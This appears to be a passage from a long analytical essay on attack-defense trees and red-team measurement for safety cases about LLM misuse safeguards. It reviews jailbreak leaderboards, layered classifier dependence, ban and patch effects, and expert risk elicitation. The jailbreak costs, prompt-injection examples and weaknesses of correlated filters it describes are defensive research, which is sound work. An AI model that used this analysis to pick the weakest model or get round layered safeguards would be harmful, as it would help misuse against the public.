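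Human approval doesn't change the score in the last row because an AND node takes only the lowest score among its children. This rule is right if the obstacle is skill, since anyone who can manage the harder step can also manage the easier one, but wrong if the obstacle is chance. If two independent safeguards each stop nine attempts out of ten, only one attempt in a hundred gets past both, but the rule counts only one safeguard, so developers who rely on layers of safeguards would get no credit for most of them.

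Nagaraja and Bahsi use the exploitability score to approximate how likely a path is, but the score isn't a probability, so a fall from 3.89 to 1.62 doesn't mean that attacks succeed 58% less often. The score also assumes that the flaw exists. The score for a published flaw in another company's software shows how easy that flaw was to exploit, not how likely the hospital's system is to have a similar one. The *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* from FIRST, which owns CVSS, has a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats the warning in *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* and adds that nobody should use CVSS as the only tool for assessing risk.

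The scale is also coarse. With the standard weights, the formula can produce only ten values for attacks over the internet, so a ten-minute jailbreak could easily get the same score as one that takes forty hours.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether vulnerability scores can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three language models scored each attack under CVSS and three other systems, and the researchers averaged the results and checked the reasoning. The scores barely varied between attacks. Scoring systems with more general factors did somewhat better than those with fixed options, such as CVSS. Averaging the models' answers may have smoothed out some differences, so the experiment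 probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers' explanation is still plausible. CVSS was built for technical flaws, and many attacks on language models cause no data breach or outage.

Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the scores become informative when an analyst applies them to whole paths instead of single attacks. Their results don't support this very well, because 13 of the 15 main branches in their three trees have a severity of exactly 7.5. They attribute this to their choice to model serious attacks over the internet and assume no defenses. They argue that the important things are how far the score falls when a defense is added and where in the tree the weakness lies. I would put more weight on where the weakness lies, since finding it doesn't require scores.

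The rule about complexity can also lower the score when an analyst finds more attacks. Suppose an analyst finds three more footholds for prompt injection, all of them difficult. The attacker can still take over a user's computer as before. But four of the eight footholds now have low complexity and four have high, and because a tie counts as high, the score for the path drops from 3.89 to 2.22. Installing the prompt filters lowers the score by the same amount. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie-break conservative, but it makes the system look safer. In the formal theory, an extra option never hurts the attacker, and a scoring rule for a safety case should preserve that property.

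In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), the same two researchers, Nagaraja and Bahsi, scored the same assistant in another way, using trees without defenses. They multiplied each risk's likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. They reported results only for the first goal, interfering with medical procedures. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scored 20, corrupted medication advice 16, unauthorized procedures 12, and mixing up two patients' information 9. These scores are more spread out than the CVSS scores, but they rest on the researchers' judgment, and review by outside experts is still to come.

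Both studies rate the same five branches for how feasible the attack is:

| Branch | Likelihood, from 1 to 5 | CVSS exploitability, at most 3.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 3.89 |
| Mismanaged sessions | 3–4 | 3.89 |
| Orchestration errors | 2–3 | 3.89 |
| Tampering with the model | 2–3 | 3.89 |
| Intercepting web traffic | 3 | 2.22 |

Intercepting web traffic is the hardest attack in the right-hand column, but in the middle column it is at least as likely as tampering with the model. The companion study rates tampering as technically difficult because the attacker needs access to the model's weights or its training process. In the CVSS study, the leaf values come from published flaws that made such access easy. The two methods therefore give different results about which attacks are easy, even though the same people applied them to the same system. Neither study compares its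 ranking with real attacks.

### When the root is misuse

In the healthcare trees, the attacker mostly starts outside the system and harms its owner or its patients. In misuse, the attacker is a customer who wants the model's answer, and the harm falls on people who may never have used the model, so much of what the healthcare trees cover does not apply.

A customer gets access by signing up. Two-step login and encrypted connections protect customers from outsiders, but they don't stop a customer from using the system to harm the public. Stolen accounts are still useful to someone who has been banned or wants an account with fewer safeguards, but they are no longer the usual way to get access.

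The closest leaf in the healthcare tree is the malicious user, for which Nagaraja and Bahsi give two defenses. Limiting what ordinary accounts can do lowers the score from 2.84 to 1.23. A developer can do this for its most dangerous capabilities, but not for everything it sells to the public. Monitoring prompts leaves the score unchanged, because detecting an attack doesn't make a single successful attempt any harder. By the same reasoning, account bans and patching wouldn't change the score either. Yet they may account for much of the difficulty of evasion, since an attacker has to find another account after a ban and another jailbreak after a patch.

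The damage part of the score fits misuse even worse. CVSS measures damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A user who gets weapon-making instructions from a model has stolen no private data, altered no records and caused no outage. The official formula gives a flaw with none of these effects a severity of zero, however easy it is to exploit. An analyst could call the failed refusal a loss of integrity, but then instructions for a weapon and an obscene poem might get the same score. Nagaraja and Bahsi also leave out effects beyond the assistant's own security domain, which is where the harm from misuse occurs.

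The analyst must also decide which outcome to put at the root of a misuse tree. If the root is "a user gets a harmful answer", the developer can test most of the leaves. If the root is "a user causes mass harm", the tree must include buying materials and working in a laboratory, which the developer can neither observe nor prevent. It must also include a path where the user does all this without the model, which no safeguard can block. To find the model's uplift, the analyst would therefore have to calculate the tree twice, once with the model and once without it.

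Finally, many steps in a misuse tree are ordinary requests, whereas an attack on a hospital usually involves something no honest user would do, such as taking over a clinician's account. Most people who ask how a toxin works are students, doctors or just curious, and a safeguard that blocks the question blocks them too. The analyst can count this as a drawback of the defense, but somebody has to estimate how large it is.

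### Whether people can read the trees

Managers and auditors would have to read a tree in a safety case, and many of them are not security engineers. Researchers had long described the notation as easy to understand, but nobody had tested this for attack-defense trees until Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, ran an online experiment with 25 people. The participants were computer science students, researchers and professors, and 80% of them had never studied the notation. They watched a training video and then did three sets of tasks:

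| Task | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Answer yes-or-no questions about trees for a bank account, a safe and a burglary | 90.7% |
| Judge true-or-false statements about abstract trees labeled with letters | 78.3% |
| Add to or change a tree as instructed | 61.3% |

Two of the researchers, both experts on the notation, had set 60% as a sufficient score. The overall average of 76.8% was significantly above that, but the 61.3% for changing trees was not. The threshold is also rather low for the first two tasks, where guessing would get half the answers right. Guessing helps little with changing a tree, so the score for that task may be better than it looks, although at least one participant scored zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the notation 4.18 for ease of use and 3.92 for usefulness.

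The group later repeated the experiment in person with 49 people. *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two sets of results agree, with minor differences. All these participants had technical backgrounds, though, and in an earlier experiment with related diagrams, computer scientists did significantly better than other people.

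In *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) gave the same tasks to 53 students with a strong computer science background and 49 with a very limited one. They found no significant difference in how well the two groups used the trees or what they thought of them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to show trees to managers, although it doesn't show that the groups are equal. With 102 participants, a very large gap would probably have shown up.

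The students also drew a tree for a scenario of their own choice. The two groups' trees were similar in size, depth and quality. But because the students chose different scenarios, the experiment can't show whether two people would draw the same tree for the same system, or how many attacks each would miss. A safety case depends on both, because an auditor who understands every node can still approve a tree that lacks the easiest attack.

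Experiments with other methods suggest that people drawing attack-defense trees may miss threats. Schiele and Gadyatskaya describe studies of STRIDE, which helps analysts look for security threats, and LINDDUN, which does the same for privacy threats. The threats that participants found were mostly correct, but they missed many, even though LINDDUN comes with a catalogue of threat trees that participants said they found useful. A fairly simple way to test this directly for misuse would be to give several teams the same model and safeguards, have them draw trees separately, and count the paths that only one team found.

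### Trees built by software

Software could draw trees faster than people and might catch attacks that people forget. In *SYNAT*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns programmers' discussions on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow into attack trees. GPT-3, a language model several generations old, first picks out the sentences that describe an attack. A smaller model then extracts the steps and the relations between them, and fixed rules assemble these into a tree. The trees contain attacks but no defenses.

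The program produced 121 trees from 192 new posts. Three security practitioners at Huawei accepted 102 of them for the company's library, which already held 241 trees, and rejected 19. Of the rejected trees, 13 described attacks that the library already covered, and 6 were hard to understand because the posts contained jargon or vague wording. The practitioners did not give inaccuracy as a reason for any rejection, but their average grade for the trees' accuracy and detail was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for trees that GPT-3 wrote by itself.

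Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the trees help people fix software. Practitioners at Huawei wrote patches for 37 known flaws, with up to ten attempts at each. They fixed 24 without any trees, 28 with the company's own trees, and all 37 when they also had the new trees. The same people apparently worked on the same flaws each time, so practice may explain part of the gain. Practice can't explain why two language models also improved with the new trees, one from 20 fixes to 33 and the other from 24 to 31.

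These results concern a library of separate attacks, where each tree only has to be correct and useful. A tree for a safety case also has to be complete, and a program that reads public posts can include only attacks that people have posted. Reading posts might still be worthwhile for jailbreaks, which people often share online. About 40% of the attacks in the 121 trees appeared on Stack Overflow before they appeared in the main public database of software flaws. But someone who has found a jailbreak and plans to use it has good reason not to post it.

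The people who prepared the program's training data agreed closely about what each post said, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But they were all reading the same text, while analysts who draw a tree for a new model have no such text and must first think of the attacks themselves.

A developer could also start from an existing safety argument. In *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) propose automatically translating safety arguments for products such as cars into attack-defense trees. For example, if a safety argument includes the requirement that an airbag must not open by accident, the attacker's goal in the tree can be to make it open. The translation carries over only the hazards that the safety engineers identified, so the tree would omit any hazard they missed.

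## Red-team measurements of how hard safeguards are to defeat

Nagaraja and Bahsi had to take the leaf values for their healthcare trees from published flaws in other companies' software. A developer drawing a misuse tree can get better values, because it owns the safeguards and can pay a red team to attack them. If a leaf value is 40 hours for getting past the output classifier, the red team can test whether that estimate is about right.

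### A safeguard evaluation, step by step

Clymer and colleagues give a detailed plan for these measurements in their example safety case. The developer in the example is imaginary, so the plan has no results, but a real developer could follow it.

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone would ask while trying to cause large-scale harm. Red teamers then try to get the model to fulfill them. They can reword a request, split it up, or start with whichever request looks easiest. They can also use anything available to a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

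The plan includes measures to keep red teamers motivated, because an unmotivated team would make any safeguard look strong. Contractors get a wage plus a bonus for exposing more risk, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Members of the public can join through a bounty program that pays only for fulfilled requests. Red teamers should not own shares in the company, because they would profit from the model's release.

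A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. The grading rules affect how many hours the red team needs. In the most realistic version, red teamers don't know the correct answer and are penalized heavily for submitting a wrong one, much as a real attacker would lose time by following bad instructions. In the easiest version, they know the answer and only have to get the model to produce it. Clymer and colleagues choose a middle course, in which red teamers don't know the answer but can submit one every five minutes without penalty.

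Each red teamer's work gives a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Suppose one red teamer spends 40 hours finding a jailbreak that then gets each answer in 15 minutes, while another needs four hours of new work for each answer. The second gets a single answer about ten times as fast, but takes 80 hours to get twenty answers, compared with 45 for the first. A leaf that gives a number of hours is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the number of answers the user needs.

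The developer tests account bans separately because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. In the main evaluation, the developer lets them continue, tells them whenever they would have lost an account, and adds hours to their score. A second red team finds out how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks. This team can't use illegal methods, so experts adjust the figure to account for attackers who might.

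Patching is also hard to test, because red teamers can use a jailbreak faster than real users would. The hypothetical developer patches every 24 hours. A red teamer with a working jailbreak could get the whole set of requests fulfilled before the next patch, while a real user could benefit from only a few answers a day. During the evaluation, the developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled requests. If red teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can hand out several variations of one to get more chances to test whether patching works.

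Finally, the developer adds the time for bans to each curve, merges the curves and extends the trend. This gives a range of likely hours for any number of requests, which the developer then feeds into a model of uplift. Combining the results this way is practical because testing all the safeguards at once is often difficult, according to *AISI's Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute.

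### Which leaf each test fills

The tests don't correspond one to one with the leaves of the invented tree:

| Test | What it measures | Place in the invented tree |
|---|---|---|
| Main evaluation | Hours to get a given number of answers past the refusal training and classifiers | The first two steps of path A, taken together |
| Ban evaluation | Hours to get a new account | "Regain access after a ban", once for each ban |
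| Patching test | How soon a jailbreak stops working | No leaf, but it determines how often the user must repeat the first two steps |
| Expert judgment | Methods that a red team cannot legally try | Path B, if the user has to steal the exempt account |

The main evaluation gives one figure for two leaves, because the red team attacks the refusal training and the classifiers together. To get separate figures, the developer would have to switch off one safeguard at a time. The analyst needs results from both evaluations to calculate the figure for the ban leaf. The tree allows for one ban, at 5 hours, but if the main evaluation shows that a typical user would lose six accounts along the way, the correct figure is 30 hours.

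Testers at the AI Security Institute have measured how long it takes to find jailbreaks for real models. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though the testers still broke every system eventually. More capable models were hardly more likely to resist, and Davies credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards. A leaf value could therefore be wrong by a factor of forty six months after it was measured, even if the tree has not changed.

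### Four models under the same attacks

Red-team hours are hard to compare between companies because the testers, requests and rules differ. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried to solve this by running the same automated attacks against four companies' leading models in the summer of 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

The study used 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

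Trying every combination on every request would have taken about 2.2 million tests, which was too expensive, so Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak, meaning one an attacker can reuse, if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests.

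| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The conditions were nearly identical, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a lower reasoning setting during the first screening. A lower setting generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, so this difference can't explain why the two models resisted jailbreaking.

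The dollar figures divide what FAR.AI spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to be reasonably sure it is reliable, so Timm and colleagues also calculated the expected cost for an attacker who screens combinations cheaply and then tests the promising ones on about a hundred requests. Excluding biology, this cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The claim that both models broke for under $300 is therefore true of FAR.AI's average spending per jailbreak, but not of this attacker's expected cost. An analyst would want the second measure for a leaf because it estimates what one attacker would pay for one jailbreak.

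Both measures count only charges for using the model and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The attacks were also fairly simple. None adapted to the model's responses, although adaptive attacks can be much more effective against strong safeguards. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test. The graders also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

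The results are harder to interpret because the automatic grader undercounted successes. Team members labeled 600 responses by hand and found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology, the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% on average and fall short. This may help explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

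The grader's misses in biology can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's combinations produced ten in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. The estimate of those misses also comes from only 60 responses. Another likely reason is that all four companies defend biology more heavily. When FAR.AI sent the biological requests without any jailbreak, each company's system blocked at least 80% of them before the model began to answer.

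FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try others. In a tree, this is an OR node with one child per model, so an attacker who will accept an answer from any model only has to defeat Grok 4.5, the easiest, however good the other models' safeguards are. A developer that draws a tree only for its own model will miss these alternatives.

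FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, but doesn't appear to have published a second edition yet.

### A lower bound on cost

For the two models on which no tested combination worked, Timm and colleagues report a cost of more than $14,200 in every domain. If a share *p* of all combinations worked on a model, the chance that none of 1,000 random picks worked would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 5% at *p* = 0.003. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than three in a thousand combinations work, and that an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing each combination gives the $14,200.

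This is far from showing that no jailbreak exists. If three in a thousand of 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 working jailbreaks. The bound also applies only to the average cost. At that rate of success, about one attacker in ten would find a jailbreak within the first 35 tries, for roughly a tenth of the average cost.

The figure is the same $14,200 for both models in all five domains, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. It reflects how long FAR.AI searched, so it can't be used to tell which of these safeguards is stronger. It also applies only to the kinds of attack FAR.AI tried. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, to help with cyberattacks.

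An attack-defense tree can handle a lower bound on cost without much difficulty. Suppose path A costs more than $14,200. If path B costs $2,000, the least cost at the root is exactly $2,000, and a more precise figure for path A wouldn't change it. If path B costs $20,000, the least cost at the root is more than $14,200, and a longer search on path A might raise that bound.

Errors in the probability are more dangerous, because an analyst might read "held" as a zero chance of defeat, and a single zero under an AND node removes the whole path from the calculation. The analyst should instead enter the upper limit, which is 0.003 for one randomly chosen combination. At that rate, someone who tried another 1,000 combinations would have a 95% chance of finding one that works.

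### Safeguards that fail together

An analyst with a good measurement for every safeguard still has to combine the measurements. In the invented tree, a request gets past the refusal training with probability 0.5 and past the output classifier with probability 0.1. Path A's value of 0.04 assumes that these two events are independent.

Suppose instead that whatever passes the classifier also passes the refusal training. The chance of passing both is then 0.1 rather than 0.05, so path A rises from 0.04 to 0.08 and the root rises from 0.088 to 1 − 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.126. At the other extreme, if the two safeguards have no weakness in common, no request passes both, so path A is impossible and the root is 0.05. Testing the safeguards separately would give the same results in each of these cases, so even perfect measurements would only show that the root lies between 0.05 and 0.126.

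Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule of counting only the hardest step would be correct for probabilities in the first of these cases, because extra layers add no protection if they share all their weaknesses. Dependence matters more as the number of layers grows. If five safeguards each let through one request in ten, together they would let through one in 100,000 if they were independent, but still one in ten if their weaknesses were identical.

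At an OR node, dependence has the opposite effect. If everyone who could succeed on path B could also succeed on path A, path B would add nothing, and the probability at the root would be 0.08 instead of 0.126. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk from having several attack paths. It also understates the risk when an attacker must defeat several layers of safeguards, which is the more serious error for a developer whose argument depends on those layers.

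Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses, alone and in combination. The defenses were filters that block harmful requests, methods that modify a request before the model sees it, and filters that block harmful answers. They chose five attacks to represent a set of 19 and calculated how much, on average, each defense reduced the attacks' success rate on two older models.

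Their best pair of request filters removed 82.3% of the attacks' success when they wanted to preserve the quality of ordinary answers, and the corresponding pair of answer filters removed 83.7%. If the two pairs were independent, using both would leave 0.177 × 0.163, or 2.9%, of the original success rate. In the experiment, 5.4% remained. The same calculation for other combinations gives:

| Defenses combined | Success remaining if independent | Success remaining when measured |
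|---|---|---|
| Two request filters and two answer filters | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Two request filters, one modification of the request, and three answer filters | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Three request filters | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Four answer filters | 2.7% | 12.4% |

The combinations work well, but less well than independent defenses would. The gap is largest for the four answer filters, which together let through more than four times as much as multiplying their individual rates predicts. These filters are separate models, but they do much the same job and seem to miss many of the same things. Defenses at different stages overlap less, so a developer with one good answer filter would probably gain more from adding a good request filter than a second answer filter.

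The middle column is a rough guide, because it multiplies averages over several attacks and models. Some of the gap may come from attacks that work well against every defense, although that is also a form of dependence. Luo and Han count a request as answered if any of several attempts succeeds, up to 80 for one kind of attack. Since a single attempt has to pass all the defenses, independent defenses would let even fewer requests through than the table shows.

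The results held up fairly well on two newer models. The four filters in the first row cut the attacks' success rate by 92.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They also rejected 8.0% and 7.2% of a set of harmless requests that sound risky, all of which the models accepted without filters. Luo and Han mostly avoided the strongest models, partly because attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs. They also chose attacks that worked against undefended models, so an attacker who studied the filters might do better.

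### Repeated attempts

The probability on a leaf usually describes one attempt, and users can try again. The invented tree's root value is 0.088, so if attempts are independent, at least one of 25 will succeed with probability 1 − 0.912²⁵, or 0.90. A user could make 25 attempts in an afternoon if each took a few minutes.

Recent tests of real models give break rates per attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that runs public red-teaming contests, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. In its November 2026 contest, the rates for 24 models ran from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These breaks are single successes, which are easier to get than the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI looked for. If every attempt were independent, the rates would imply the following:

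| Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (lowest in the November contest) | 231 | 767 |
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical) | 50 | 164 |
| 2.9% (GPT-6.2 Astra, biological) | 24 | 79 |
| 8.8% (invented tree) | 8 | 25 |
| 11.4% (highest in the November contest) | 6 | 20 |

Real attempts are not independent, though. Someone who repeats a method that has just failed will probably fail again, and some people are much better at this than others. Gray Swan also publishes contest totals: 4,508 red teamers made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and about 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, almost anyone who made a few hundred would have succeeded. Many of the others may have given up early, but the successes are probably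 also concentrated among skilled people. If so, the table overstates most users' chance of success and understates that of the most skilled, who matter more for a safety case.

A leaf that is assigned a probability needs a limit on the number of attempts, such as "passes the classifier within 50 attempts". The attacker's skill should also be specified, since a professional is more likely to succeed in 50 attempts than a beginner.

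Account bans can set this budget. In the invented tree, a ban is a step that every user on path A has to get past, but it may be more realistic to treat it as a limit on how often someone can try. Suppose that each attempt gets past the refusal training and the classifier with probability 0.05, that the developer bans an account after ten failed attempts, and that the user regains access after each ban with probability 0.8. The chance of succeeding before losing access permanently is then about 0.77. If the developer bans accounts after two failed attempts, it falls to 0.35. Banning sooner more than halves the risk without making the model or its classifiers harder to fool, although the developer would also ban more honest users by mistake. A leaf that gives only the chance of fooling the classifier on one attempt would leave out this benefit.

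### Testing one node or the whole path

A developer can test the safeguards one at a time or attack the whole system from outside. The security consultant Christian Schneider (2026), in *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, recommends mostly testing single nodes and using the tree to choose them. The tester gets direct access to one safeguard, as if an attacker had already passed everything before it. The analyst then adds the results to the tree to see whether the remaining safeguards on each path make up for a weak one.

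Schneider's example is an assistant that reads a company's email, attacked by an outsider who hides instructions in a message. The method would work equally well for misuse. He would first test nodes where several paths meet, nodes that are the only barrier on a path, and pairs of safeguards that supposedly back each other up. In the invented tree, the output classifier would be a natural node to test first, since most of path A's difficulty depends on it.

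The main advantage of testing a classifier directly is that the tester can send it thousands of texts without first having to find a jailbreak. Rates measured on small samples are imprecise. Schneider considers 30 to 50 tests enough for a rough estimate at an unimportant node. If 15% of 40 tests get through, the true rate could easily be 11 percentage points higher or lower. Narrowing that margin to 2 points takes about 1,200 tests.

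Testing single nodes also makes rare failures easier to measure. If two independent safeguards each let through one request in a hundred, only one in 10,000 passes both. A team that attacked the whole system would need about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures, to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000. Testing the safeguards separately would give a rough estimate in a few hundred attempts. But multiplying the two rates is only valid if the safeguards are independent, which separate tests can't establish.

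Schneider makes the same point about layers that fail to the same kind of attack, and he reserves tests of the whole path for the most serious risks. Testing a single node doesn't show whether an attacker can reach it or how the safeguards affect one another. For example, a tester might send plainly worded harmful answers to the output classifier and find that it catches nearly all of them. In a real attack, the user may have gotten the model to answer in an unusual form that the classifier is worse at recognizing. The direct test would then overstate how often the classifier catches the attacker's texts.

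A developer can partly avoid this problem by testing the safeguards in sequence. It collects requests that have passed the refusal training, along with the model's answers, and measures what fraction of those answers pass the classifier. If the rate is 0.1, as in the invented tree, multiplying it by 0.5 is correct. If it is 0.2, the chance of passing both safeguards is 0.1, and path A is at 0.08. Multiplying the rates doesn't require assuming independence, because the second rate is measured only on requests that passed the first safeguard. The developer still has to find enough successful jailbreaks to test with, which is difficult when the refusal training is good.

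FAR.AI tested whole systems, and the main evaluation in Clymer and colleagues' plan tests everything except bans. Such a test measures an AND node directly, so the analyst doesn't need to multiply probabilities or assume independence. But it doesn't show which layer stopped the attack, and the developer has to rerun it after any change to a safeguard. Testing single nodes is more useful for finding what to fix, while a whole-path test is better evidence that the path is blocked. If the two kinds of test disagree, the developer should use the whole-path result in the safety case and look for a weakness that the layers share.

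## Expert estimates and the problem of invented probabilities

To estimate uplift, a developer needs to know how many people want forbidden answers from a model in order to do harm, how long they would keep trying, how often those who got the answers would succeed in causing harm, and how much damage would follow. A red team can measure how many hours it takes to get twenty such answers out of the model, but it can't measure any of these four quantities, so the developer usually has to get them from experts.

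Experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable database of biological attacks, so experts in that field have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened.

The objection is that such numbers are invented and that a tree makes them look precise. Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, report that in practice a small, concrete step is not easier to put a number on than a whole attack, although people who draw trees often assume it is. For example, a company may know how often criminals copy bank cards at cash machines, but not how often they do it with one particular kind of audio device. A tree therefore needs numbers at the level where data are scarcest, yet its result can look as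 precise as 8.8%.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who had much the same worry that adding detail to any kind of model when data are poor can create a false sense of accuracy. Nobody can check the models against real outcomes, the way insurers check flood models against floods, because the catastrophes in question haven't occurred.

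### Two groups with the same evidence

The research organization SaferAI has done some of the most detailed work on getting numerical estimates from experts. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a criminal group creating malware and getting it working, a single step of an attack on a large company. Forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

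The experts then had to imagine that the group had a language model, and their only evidence about the model was the hardest puzzle it could solve. The study used five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it with a small group and revised it. Seven experts finished, and Murray and colleagues later dropped answers from two who had misread the question.

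For a puzzle that took the fastest team about four hours, the remaining estimates were:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Group A thought that a model this capable would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that solving puzzles shows little because real malware development is much messier. If SaferAI had recruited only one of the groups, it would have reported a near-consensus of either 58% or 33%. Agreement among experts who have just talked to each other is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

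The exercise did show what the groups disagreed about, however. They had the same information about the model but differed over whether puzzles resemble the real task. Researchers can study that question, for example by measuring how well people do the real task with and without the model. If the experts had only written that the model "significantly" helps attackers, the disagreement might have gone unnoticed.

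### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI then modeled whole attacks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, the researchers built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors to get the expected damage per year:

*number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

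To calculate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of what hackers do. The catalogue has 14 "tactics", or aims, such as getting into a network, moving from one machine to another, and taking data out. Under each tactic it lists "techniques", or specific ways to achieve that aim. A model includes only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack.

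The numbers came from several sources:

1. Murray and colleagues estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, from incident data and case studies, and an outside expert reviewed each model.
2. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 whom SaferAI had approached, estimated how AI would change the factors in one model, a ransomware attack on a small business. The model had ten factors and the study used five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to provide 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. After an online discussion, the experts did it all again.
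3. For the other eight models, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert looked through its estimates for implausible values.
4. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. In this method, a computer draws a random value for every uncertain factor, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. Each draw took all its values from the same expert, since someone who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about the others.

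In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage, and none of the four factors was mainly responsible across the models. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of that time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the original estimates without AI, which cut off the rare, very expensive attacks and so lowered the average. The count of seven out of nine therefore depends partly on the width and shape of the ranges that a language model produces.

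The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. But the quantities matter just as much to the result, because the model multiplies all four factors. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave suitably wide ranges, but others who were just as far from it seemed sure of their answers. One expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

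On the one model that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated quantities were as much as 70% lower. The differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated one. If the same pattern holds for the other eight models, their results are too low.

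Jackson and colleagues also see a circularity in using simulated experts, since the tool estimating the danger is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. The overlap was even closer here, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts and its own Cybench score helped set the level of AI capability treated as current.

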